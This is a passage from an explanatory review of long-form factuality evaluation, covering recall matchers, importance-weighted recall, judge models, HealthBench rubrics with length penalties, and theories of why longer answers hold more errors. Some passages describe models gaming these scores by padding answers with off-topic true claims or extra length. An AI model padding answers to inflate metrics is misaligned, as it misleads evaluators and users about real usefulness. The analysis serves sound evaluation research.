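| Matcher | QAMPARI: matches that were right | QAMPARI: real matches found | ExpertQA: matches that were right | ExpertQA: real matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
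| Word overlap | 76% | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| One prompt to a judge model | 36% | 92% | 43% | 40% |
| LongRecall | 90% | 91% | 74% | 44% |

On the list questions, the single prompt reported about 2.6 times as many matches as really existed, which would make answers look far more complete than they were. LongRecall reported almost exactly the right number. On the specialist paragraphs, LongRecall found fewer than half of the real matches and reported only about 60% as many as existed. At that rate, an answer covering half of the reference facts would get a recall of about 30%. Low recall on free-flowing text can therefore result from matches the matcher missed as well as from facts the answer left out.

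The labels treated as correct in this test came from another language model, Llama 3.3-70B, which had agreed closely with the researchers' own judgements on a smaller sample. When people and models disagreed, it was usually about how strictly to judge a match. For example, one answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which the reference fact mentioned. The people accepted this as a match, but the models did not.

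### Weighting facts by importance

Ordinary recall counts every fact on the list equally. *Beyond Precision*, from April 2026, gives each fact its own weight, and it builds its lists from documents instead of from other answers.

For each question, the method retrieves documents from Wikipedia or Google Search. A language model extracts short factual statements from each passage, using VeriScore's approach, and the program groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. A judge model then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5. Relevance (*r*) is how directly the fact helps answer the question, and salience (*s*) is how central it is to the topic. The importance of a fact is

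*imp* = α(*r* − 1)/4 + β(*s* − 1)/4,

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. With both set to 1, importance runs from 0 to 2, and a fact with the lowest rating on both scales counts for nothing. The judge's instructions also describe salience in terms of answering the question, so the two ratings probably overlap.

The program can keep the whole list or only the most important facts. Another prompt asks whether the answer covers each fact, with the strict test that a careful reader who had only the answer would be confident that the fact is true. Ordinary recall then follows from the formula above, while the weighted version counts each fact in proportion to its importance:

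weighted recall = total importance of covered facts ÷ total importance of all facts on the list.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Answers D and E both explain how the Panama Canal came to be built. Each makes three supported claims, and each claim matches one fact on a list of six.

| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
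| A French company began the canal in the 1880s and failed | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | D |
| The United States backed Panama's independence in 1903 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | D |
| The United States took over the work in 1904 | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | D |
| The canal is about 80 km long | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | E |
| The *Ancon* made the first official passage | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | E |
| Panama took full control of the canal in 1999 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | E |

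Answers D and E both have a detail level of 3, a hallucination rate of 0% and an ordinary recall of 50%. The six importance scores add up to 7.5. D covers 5.75 of that, for a weighted recall of 77%, while E covers 1.75, for 23%. Weighted recall is the only one of these measures that distinguishes D, which answers the question, from E, which mostly does not.

*Beyond Precision* tested six models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It took its questions from the FActScore biographies, LongFact and LongForm. A language model wrote the LongForm prompts to fit existing documents. The ranges below give every fact equal weight.

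| Questions | Facts per list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| LongFact | 7.4 | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm | 10.2 | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

The paper concludes that models have much higher precision than recall. This is true of all six models on the biographies and LongForm, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The precision figures are also suspiciously low. The best model scored only 14% on the biographies, and most of the failed claims were unsupported by the retrieved documents, not contradicted by them. The documents may have contained too little information. If so, the results are weak evidence that models omit more than they invent.

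The LongFact results are more useful for comparing measures of detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, so by claim count the Gemini model's answers were 56% more detailed. Multiplying by average precision gives roughly 17 supported claims per answer for the Gemini model and 15 for GPT-4o-mini. Recall was almost the same, at 44.4% and 42.6%, so the Gemini model's extra 22 claims added very little of what was on the lists. Recall has no penalty for false or unnecessary claims, so a model can raise it by writing everything that might be on the list.

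*Beyond Precision* also used the importance scores to shorten the lists to the most important fact or the five most important. Models covered these shorter lists more reliably than the complete ones. A model that leaves out many facts may therefore still include the main ones.

Importance has a clear meaning for some questions but not for others. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler labels from a 2003 test of question-answering systems. A fact is "vital" if a good answer needs it and "okay" if it is merely good to have. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the most important information from each of its answers to 6,733 questions, then compared ordinary recall with recall of the vital facts alone.

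For questions with a single answer, such as which tribe Geronimo belonged to, ordinary recall fell by 31%, from 27.7% to 19.1%, and vital recall fell by 48%, from 52.4% to 27.5%. The labels therefore made the measure more sensitive to the missing information. Factual precision stayed at about 83%, because deleting a true claim does not make the remaining claims false.

For open questions, including biographies, the labels made hardly any difference, as ordinary recall fell by 24% and vital recall by 27%. The judge model labelled 39% of claims in the original answers to open questions as vital, compared with 19% for single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, accomplishments or birthplace matters most in a biography.

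## How is helpfulness measured, and what does it add?

A list of reference facts can be used to check whether an answer addresses its question, but many open questions have no good list. Without one, an answer can score well on accuracy and detail and still be of little use. Answer C, for example, has 57 supported claims and a hallucination rate of only 5%, but is mostly off topic.

Evaluators try to catch such answers by removing irrelevant claims, rejecting answers that avoid the question, asking a judge model which of two answers is better, or scoring answers against expert-written criteria.

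### Removing irrelevant claims

SAFE uses a language model to check whether each claim is relevant to the question and discards the irrelevant ones. Suppose 10 of C's 60 claims are true but off topic because they are about the canal, while all of B's claims are on topic. The table shows the effect of a filter that makes no mistakes.

| Treatment of irrelevant claims | B: supported claims | B: precision | C: supported claims | C: precision |
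|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them like any others | 34 | 85% | 57 | 95% |
| Discard them, as SAFE does | 34 | 85% | 10 | 100% |
| Keep them in the total but give no credit | 34 | 85% | 10 | 17% |

Discarding the irrelevant claims puts B ahead on detail, but it also removes C's three errors and lowers C's hallucination rate to zero. This rule neither rewards nor penalizes C for going off topic. Only the last rule, which matches the human version of FActScore, penalizes going off topic.

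Zhao and colleagues call SAFE's filter unnecessary because current models follow instructions well enough to stay on topic. They are probably right about ordinary answers. If an answer contains nothing irrelevant, the filter can only add computation and remove relevant claims by mistake, as it did in Song and colleagues' test.

But Zhao and colleagues examined GPT-4o's answers to broad requests, such as a request for a person's biography. Almost any true statement about the person is relevant to a request like that. They also had not trained the model to raise its factuality score.

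Training can teach a model to go off topic. Suppose a model knows little about one of the canal's engineers and writes a biography with ten claims, six of them true. If it adds 20 true claims about the canal itself, its factual precision rises from 60% to 87% and its detail level from 6 to 26. Training that rewards these two numbers will favour the padded version whenever the model produces it, so the model can learn to pad its answers. Researchers have trained models this way and got off-topic answers. A filter that does slightly more harm than good on ordinary answers can therefore be worth using when the score is also the target of training.

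### Rejecting answers that avoid the question

A relevance filter does not catch vague answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in its description of a Google benchmark where models answer requests about a document supplied with the prompt. A user asks what a research report lists as the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the model replies that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but has some challenges too. Every claim in this vague reply is relevant and supported by the report.

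FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts and counts an answer as accurate only if the prompt and its document support every claim that needs support. That rule alone would reward models for saying very little, so three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also check whether each answer sufficiently addresses the request. An answer that fails all three checks is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate, even if it is faithful to the document.

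This eligibility check lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most and fell from first place to second, although its gap to the other leading model was within the margin of error both before and after the check.

The effect could be this small because few answers were evasive or because the judges missed most of the evasive ones. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 answers with known labels, and each judge classified about 67% to 70% of them correctly. The judges' error rates were 63%, 74% and 81% on one class of answers and 5% to 16% on the other. The paper does not state which class is which, but the high rates almost certainly refer to ineligible answers that the judges let through, because the benchmark scores would have been far lower if the judges had rejected most acceptable answers. If so, GPT-4o caught only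 19% of the ineligible answers. The combined check cannot have caught more than that in the test, because it rejects an answer only when all three judges agree.

Jacovi and colleagues required agreement so that the check would remove only the worst answers and the benchmark would still mainly measure faithfulness to the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the check in the second version of the benchmark, with different judge models and a revised prompt.

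Even a perfect eligibility check would only set a minimum. Once an answer does enough to pass, extra detail gets no credit and adds chances to fail. A would therefore beat B and C, as long as the judges accepted its three sentences as an answer.

### Asking a judge which answer is better

A judge model can assess the whole answer instead. The evaluator shows the judge a question with two answers, one from the model under test and one from a fixed comparison model, and asks which is better. The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

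A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the comparison model. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare answers from ten models, including its own. GPT-4o's answers won 34% of the time against Claude 3.5, 74% against Gemini 2.0 and 99% against Mistral-7B.

Win rates also depend on which model is the judge. Gemini 2.0 beat GPT-4o in 47% of comparisons when Gemini was the judge, but in only 26% when the judge was GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. Xian and colleagues take this as evidence that judges favour their own answers. But Gemini's verdicts on most other pairs were also closer to even than the other judges', so self-preference may not explain the whole gap. The three models finished in the same order under all three judges, which is a reason to trust the rankings more than the win rates.

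Judges may also favour long answers. Xian and colleagues sorted answers into five equal groups by length and compared the judges' scores with those of human raters. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, the judges' scores rose more steeply with length than the human scores did. On two other sets of questions, Claude 3.5 gave longer answers higher scores. GPT-4o and Gemini gave fairly stable average scores across lengths, but they seldom gave a long answer a low score, whereas people did. Xian and colleagues deny any significant length bias in their introduction but report one in their results and conclusion. They show the bias only in charts, so its size is unclear.

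Adding more questions to a test does not remove a bias like this. Suppose two models are equally good but one always writes more. If a judge decides 80% of comparisons on merit and gives the other 20% to the longer answer, the wordier model wins half of the first group and all of the second, for a win rate of 60%.

A preference for length would do less harm if knowledgeable readers shared it. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,323 pairs of answers to 1,618 questions from Chinese exams and a Reddit forum for plain explanations. Annotators with a background in the subject compared each pair with a reference answer, then chose the more accurate and complete answer or declared a tie. The table shows how often other evaluators agreed with them, averaged over the English and Chinese questions.

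| Evaluator | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Three other people, with doctorates | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| A rule based only on length | 47.7% |

When Fan and colleagues left out ties, the length rule matched the annotators' preferences 49.8% of the time, about the same as chance.

The judge models did better than the length rule but much worse than the other people. Fan and colleagues deliberately made the pairs hard by matching human answers with similar exam marks or upvotes and using two models of similar strength. On an older set of about 260 expert comparisons, GPT-5 agreed with the experts 68.9% of the time. More recent judges may do better on both sets.

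Automatic judges also rarely detect when two answers are equally good. GPT-4o detected the most ties of the seven models compared on this point, but only 9% of those in English and 15% of those in Chinese. Judges often disagree with each other, too. On the English answer pairs, agreement between judges was at best moderate after correcting for chance, and some judges agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict.

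Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini. The most common were misidentifying the key points and failing to mark an answer down for irrelevant or false details. GPT-4o made a related mistake on a question about how police track down a fugitive. It marked one answer down for mentioning credit cards. Its stated reason was that the reference answer called this method ineffective, but the reference answer printed in the paper does not mention credit cards.

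Xian and colleagues likewise found that judges' ratings matched people's slightly better for informativeness than for correctness. A model can therefore win more comparisons while making more errors, as some reasoning models have.

A more detailed prompt raised the average rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human ratings from 0.42 to 0.55 on a set of ambiguous factual questions, but made little difference on the other two sets.

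### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge uses to grade answers to one particular question. Experts write the criteria in advance, and each is worth a set number of points. OpenAI's *HealthBench* has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. The model being tested replies to the last message in a conversation, and a grader model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's scoring rule, which divides the total points for the criteria met by the maximum possible score.

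A newer version, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), tests the tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, such as reasoning through a diagnosis or writing a note. At least three physicians wrote and reviewed the rubric for each task. The benchmark has 525 tasks, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to OpenMFM's review of the paper, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Unsafe or harmful behaviour receives negative points.

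An invented rubric for the Panama Canal question shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the failed French attempt | 8 | | ✓ | |
| Explains the role of Panama's independence | 7 | | ✓ | |
| Mentions the diseases that killed the workers | 5 | | ✓ | |
| Gives the builder and the opening date | 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives a wrong date for the American takeover | −5 | | ✓ | |
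| **Score (maximum 25)** | | **20%** | **80%** | **20%** |

The rubric ranks B first and gives C no credit for its digressions. But B lost points for only one of its six errors, because the rubric's writer had anticipated only that one. An evaluator still has to check the claims to measure the hallucination rate.

Rubric scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Soskin Hicks and colleagues asked physicians in the relevant specialty to complete the same tasks with web access and no time limit. The physicians scored only 32.1 on writing and documentation tasks, according to OpenMFM, while a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 64.1. About a third of all the tasks came from deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and the selection favoured tasks that were difficult for recent OpenAI models. The physicians' score therefore does not show how often specialists write poor notes.

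Rubrics can reward length, a weakness they share with judges' preferences. A longer answer has more chances to meet the positive criteria. C lost no points for its 50 irrelevant claims, and would have gained points if one of them had matched a criterion.

### OpenAI's length adjustment

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that models can use long answers to raise their HealthBench scores without becoming more useful or safer. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. If *L* is the average length of a model's final answers in characters, the formula for HealthBench Professional is

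adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (*L* − 2,000) ÷ 500.

GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2, and its answers averaged 3,185 characters. That is 1,185 characters over the 2,000-character limit, or 2.37 steps of 500, so the penalty is about 3.5 points and the adjusted score is 64.7. Answers under the limit gain points at the same rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that OpenAI estimated the slope of 1.47 by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes, and fitting a straight line to length and score. For example, OpenMFM reports that changing the setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points. The penalty for that added length is 3.8 points, which cancels almost the whole gain.

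The adjustment therefore treats the text that a model adds at a higher verbosity setting as worthless on average. This is a strong assumption, because the extra 3.9 points came from criteria that physicians chose to include. OpenAI says that longer answers may be better when they add valuable information, but the adjustment cancels the average benefit of such information along with the benefit of padding. A model's adjusted score rises only if the model gains more than 1.47 points per 500 added characters.

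The slope of OpenAI's length penalty depends on how much its own models gain by writing more, and extra text from another company's model might be worth more or less. If the penalty is meant to account for the reader's time, its slope should depend instead on how readers value that time. The penalty is also the same for true and false text, so a false statement loses extra points only if a criterion catches the error.

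Using 2,000 characters as the neutral length does not affect comparisons, since changing it would move every model's score by the same amount. The slope, however, can change the ranking. OpenAI uses a slope of 2.99 on the original HealthBench.

| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
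| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |

The adjustment moves Astra from third place to first. With any slope below about 1.7, including the 1.47 used for HealthBench Professional, Terra would have stayed ahead of Astra. On HealthBench Professional, the five models rank in the same order with or without the adjustment, so Astra's lead does not depend on the slope.

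A straight-line adjustment also gives odd results for very short answers. On HealthBench Hard, a harder version of the test, the slope is 3.92. If OpenAI sets no limit on the bonus, a model that returned nothing would gain 15.7 points for brevity, while GPT-5.3 Instant, an older model, has an adjusted score of 20.2.

Another approach is to set a length limit for each case. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, does this because the platform JD Health limits how much a doctor can write in each turn. The rubric includes the limit alongside its medical criteria. If an answer only has to stay within the limit, a model gains nothing by cutting useful detail from one that already fits. However, someone has to decide how long each answer can be, which OpenAI's single formula avoids.

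## Why does a more detailed answer tend to contain a larger share of errors?

Longer answers can meet more of a rubric's criteria, but they also tend to have a higher hallucination rate. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If an answer has T claims and S of them are supported, adding a claim that has probability *p* of being supported changes the expected precision by

(*p* − S/T) ÷ (T + 1).

The change is negative whenever *p* is below the answer's current precision. Answer B on the Panama Canal had 40 claims and a precision of 85%. Adding a claim with an 80% chance of being true would lower B's expected precision, even though the claim is probably right. One such claim lowers it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but a model that doubles the length of an answer adds dozens of claims.

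Suppose a model states its surest facts first and writes them in batches of ten.

| Claims so far | Chance that each claim in the latest batch is true | Expected supported claims | Expected false claims | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 20 | 90% | 18.8 | 1.2 | 94% |
| 30 | 75% | 26.3 | 3.7 | 88% |
| 40 | 55% | 31.8 | 8.2 | 80% |

From the first row to the last, the number of supported claims roughly triples, while the hallucination rate rises tenfold, from 2% to about 20%. Even the last batch adds more true claims (5.5) than false ones (4.5). Scores that combine precision with detail differ in how probable a claim must be before adding it raises the score.

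An answer's precision depends on which claims it includes, not on their order. If a model cut the 40-claim answer to ten claims at random, the expected precision would still be 80%. The argument therefore depends on models giving their most reliable facts first, so that a shorter answer keeps them. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, found this pattern in Wikipedia-style biographies. Models began with correct facts and later gave incorrect ones, so stopping earlier made the text more accurate but less informative.

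### GPT-4o at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for answers of around 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words and checked the claims with BAFE. The answers covered the 183 people from FActScore and 140 other topics from LongFact, such as the Hendra virus.

Precision on the biographies was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other topics it fell less, from 98.1% for the shortest answers to 96.9% for the longest. Checker errors may account for some of this decline, since longer answers probably include more obscure claims.

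The amount of correct information grew far more than precision fell. If the number of claims rises in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has about 4.8 times as many supported claims and about 8.6 times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one.

Under the same assumption, the added text alone is roughly 90% accurate in the second hundred words and 89% accurate in the three hundred after that. Accuracy dropped early and then hardly changed, a much gentler decline than in the invented batches. A related test found a similar pattern by sentence, with support for 97.1% of the claims in the first sentence of a biography, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% in everything after the first. An opening sentence usually gives a person's occupation and date of birth, which many sources repeat.

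### Three possible causes

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, all on biographies.

One possible explanation is error propagation. A model's earlier words are part of the input for each new word, so an early mistake could lead to others. The weak correlation between neighbouring claims is evidence against this. To test it more directly, the researchers altered facts in the first sentence of each biography, such as changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there.

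| Precision | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered opening | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The added errors had almost no effect on the rest of the text. But this was a mild test, because most claims in the altered sentences were still true and little else in a biography depends on the person's birthday. An opening that gave Ford the wrong profession would be more likely to cause further errors.

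Another possibility is that a long text is harder to continue accurately, whatever it contains. To test this, Zhao and colleagues requested biographies in two parts, varied the length of the first, and checked only the second, a 200-word section on the person's career. The length of the first part made no meaningful difference to the precision of the career section. Precision went from 92.50% to 92.26% when the first part covered early life and grew from 100 to about 400 words, and from 92.49% to 92.79% when it covered personal life and grew from about 150 to 450 words.

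The third explanation is that the model runs out of facts it knows well, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion. They compared two ways of requesting 400-word answers. In the single-topic version, each answer covered one topic, such as early life or career. In the multiple-topic version, each answer gave 200 words to each of two topics, and the researchers requested answers in both orders. Both versions devoted the same total number of words to each topic, but the single-topic answers had to go deeper.

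Going deeper into a single topic lowered precision for every pair of topics. Answers on early life and career had a precision of 86.0% in the single-topic version and 88.3% in the multiple-topic version. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. The gap was similar for the third pair.

This comparison is the best evidence for exhaustion because it holds the length of each answer constant. It is still indirect, since Zhao and colleagues could not examine the knowledge stored in GPT-4o. One of their examples fits the explanation poorly. A 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly had him serving as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010, but the 200-word version wrongly dated his appointment to 2009. Since the model gave the right date in the shorter answer, it had not run out of knowledge about the appointment.

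### Do newer models show the same decline?

The remedy depends on the cause. If a model has run out of reliable facts, it needs more knowledge or a shorter answer. If early errors cause later ones, catching the first error would make the rest of the answer more accurate without removing any detail.

Several studies from 2026 compare claims near the start of an answer with claims near the end, instead of requesting answers of different lengths. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families with reasoning modes off. Errors generally became more frequent towards the end of an answer. On questions about people, places and things from real chatbot conversations, the increase was statistically significant for ten of the eleven models.

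Chakrabarti argues that larger models are less reliable because their error rate rises faster over the course of an answer. The table shows results for three Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual questions. The last column is the product of the first two results, and it is approximate because those results come from separate statistical fits.

| Model | Error rate at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied error rate at the end |
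|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% |

The largest model has the largest relative rise in errors, but it starts from a much lower error rate. By the end of an answer, the 32-billion-parameter model is about as accurate as the 4-billion-parameter model is at the beginning. The smallest model's error rate starts at 63%, so it cannot rise by more than 59% of its value. These figures are good evidence that accuracy declines within answers, but not that larger models are less reliable overall.

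Chakrabarti attributes the pattern to error propagation, in which one error leads to another. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported one. That gap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, close to the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1-8B. The two studies therefore differ mainly in how they interpret the data. Neighbouring claims usually concern the same part of a subject, so a model with little information about someone's childhood will make several errors in a row even if none of them causes the next. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. This accounts for differences in difficulty between subjects, but not between passages within an answer.

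Chakrabarti also tested an intervention. After a model's first error, a program compared the model's probabilities for each next word with those of a stronger model. Where these differed too much, the program adjusted the weaker model's choices to reduce the spread of the disagreement while keeping its average the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Chakrabarti takes this as proof that the lingering disagreement causes later errors. But the adjustment uses the stronger model's probabilities, so it may also pass on some of that model's knowledge. If so, errors would fall even if earlier mistakes had done no harm.

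Tasks that need no stored facts give better evidence that errors can propagate. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on problems with a single computable answer. One task was to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). Models were more accurate early in an answer than late, and when 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. This comparison probably overstates propagation, because the researchers matched items by position, and one skipped letter can make every later letter count as wrong.

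In a controlled test on the DNA task, researchers changed earlier letters in a model's answer and had the model write a later letter again. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. Answer length had a separate effect, 95% of which had appeared after about 67 letters. Every letter in this task is equally easy, so exhaustion cannot explain the results. However, a model that copies a pattern from its own earlier text should be more likely to repeat a mistake in this task than in a biography, where a wrong birthday implies little about later events.

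Two other studies found no growth in the share of errors. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in hallucinations towards the end of answers, but its chart covers only answers with up to 12 claims. A model may not exhaust its reliable facts in so short a text. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in long stories written by models and found that they increased roughly in proportion to length, so their density stayed about the same. Exhaustion would predict this, since a writer of fiction can invent new details without running out.

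Current evidence suggests that exhaustion better explains the errors in biographies and similar factual answers, while propagation matters more when later steps build on earlier ones. Many answers involve both. For example, a model that misidentifies a disease may then give an accurate, detailed description of the wrong treatment.

### Is the conflict unavoidable?

If every claim a model could add were as reliable as its first, more detail would not lower precision. In the example with four batches, if each of the 40 claims had a 98% chance of being true, expected precision would stay at 98% as batches were added. Whether the conflict is unavoidable therefore depends on whether a model must know some facts less well than others or must be unable to tell which of its beliefs are true.

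*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a problem of limited memory. It considers a long list of plausible claims, such as every possible birthday for every person, of which a few, chosen at random, are true. The model sees all the true claims and no false ones during training. Because the true claims follow no pattern, the model can recognise them only by storing information about them.

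The model gives each claim a confidence score and accepts those above a threshold. Let α be the share of true claims it accepts (its recall), β the share of false claims it accepts, and *R* the average information that its scores carry per true claim, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When true claims are extremely rare among the candidates, the theorem gives

β ≥ exp(−(*R* + *h*(α)) ÷ α),

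where *h*(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). For example, with a budget of 3 nats per fact, the minimum values are:

| Share of true claims accepted | Minimum share of false claims accepted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.06% |

A model that has too little memory for its facts cannot recognise most of them without also accepting some falsehoods. With a stricter threshold it accepts fewer falsehoods, but by this formula, it can get below the minimum level of falsehoods for its current recall only by rejecting more true claims.

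β is the share of all the false claims the model could have made that it accepts, so it is not a hallucination rate. There are 364 wrong dates for every correct birthday, so accepting 5% of false claims would let in about 18 wrong dates per person. How many of these reach an answer depends on which accepted claims the model writes down, which the theorem does not cover.

The result builds on *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026), which explains why limited memory leads to confident errors and not just to forgetting. Guo and Li consider a model that estimates the probability that each claim is true and is penalized based on the logarithm of its error. The best use of limited memory is to give every fact and some falsehoods the same high confidence, and to give the remaining falsehoods zero. No confidence threshold can then separate the facts from the falsehoods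 scored like them. Guo and Li saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on invented identity numbers and real ISBNs.

They conclude that filtering a model's claims after training only moves the model along its frontier, the set of best combinations of low hallucination rate and high detail that it can reach. In the example with four batches, dropping the last 20 claims is one such move, which raises precision from 80% to 94% but removes 13 supported claims.

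### When a model must answer every question

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, use a simpler setting to study how accurately a model can recall facts it has seen. There are *N* questions, each with *K* possible answers and a correct one chosen at random. The model sees the answers to *M* of the questions in training, stores at most *B* bits, and then has to answer a question drawn at random from all *N*. Its expected error rate is at least

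(*M*/*N*) × δ(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) × (1 − 1/*K*).

The first term is the error from storing too many facts in too little space, where δ(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate when each fact gets *r* bits. The second term is the error from guessing on questions the model never saw. The function δ comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much accuracy a compressed copy must lose.

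Storing one fact perfectly takes about 3.3 bits when there are ten possible answers, so a 160-bit memory holds about 48 facts. Wang and colleagues calculated what happens to a model with this memory as it is given more facts from a set of 5,000 questions.

| Facts seen in training | Bits per fact | Minimum error on facts seen | Minimum error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
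| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the model memorizes more facts, it recalls each one less reliably but answers slightly more questions correctly in total. Longer answers likewise contain more correct information but have a higher error rate.

The formula assumes that the model always answers. A model that could decline might store 48 facts perfectly and answer only those questions, with no errors. Wang and colleagues also assume that the model can identify which questions it saw in training without using any memory, but in reality this information takes up memory too. Recording which 50 of the 5,000 questions it had seen would take about 400 bits, two and a half times the memory available for the answers. A model can therefore avoid errors by declining, but determining when to decline may take a great deal of memory.

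Experiments on real models show the same pattern, though not the exact numbers. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to match invented names with labels randomly chosen from a set of ten, using small add-on modules that limited how much it could learn. With a module of fixed size, the model's errors on pairings it had seen rose as the researchers added more pairings, and larger modules delayed this rise.

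### Allowing errors does not always buy more variety

Another line of theory studies programs that see examples from an unknown set of valid sentences and must produce new ones. "Breadth" here means how much of the set the program eventually produces. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found that producing only valid sentences becomes much harder when the program must also cover the whole set. They suggest that feedback that includes examples of invalid sentences could help. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) also requires the program to achieve breadth in good time, and concludes that it can do so if it is allowed rare hallucinations, which cannot be eliminated entirely.

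Accepting more errors does not always bring more variety, however. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) constructed a case in which a program can stop making errors after some point but covers a negligible share of the valid sentences, even if it is allowed any number of errors. This result concerns infinite sequences of sentences, so it offers little guidance on how many facts a chatbot should put in one answer.

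### What search and better knowledge change

The memory limits depend on assumptions that developers can partly change, most importantly that the model has to store every fact in its own parameters. Retrieval lets a model look up documents while it writes, so it doesn't have to store the facts it can find there. Guo and Li give this as the reason retrieval reduces hallucinations, as do Wang and colleagues.

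Suppose search raised each claim's chance of being true to 95% in the third and fourth batches. The 40-claim answer would then have 37.8 expected supported claims instead of 31.8, and its precision would be 94.5%, slightly higher than that of the original 20-claim answer.

Retrieval has limits because the model must still find the right source and use it correctly. Spataru and colleagues tried to correct drifting biographies by calling an external service, but this didn't work, though they used models from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues put many facts into the prompt and asked about one near the middle in different words. Models made more errors as the number of facts grew. A long answer that draws on dozens of documents may have the same problem.

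More memory per fact also helps. In Xu and colleagues' theorem, each additional bit per fact halves the minimum share of false claims that a model with perfect recall must accept, though the minimum never reaches zero in their idealised setting. Developers can increase the memory per fact by building larger models or by training more on the facts in question, but general training may leave little memory for rarely mentioned facts.

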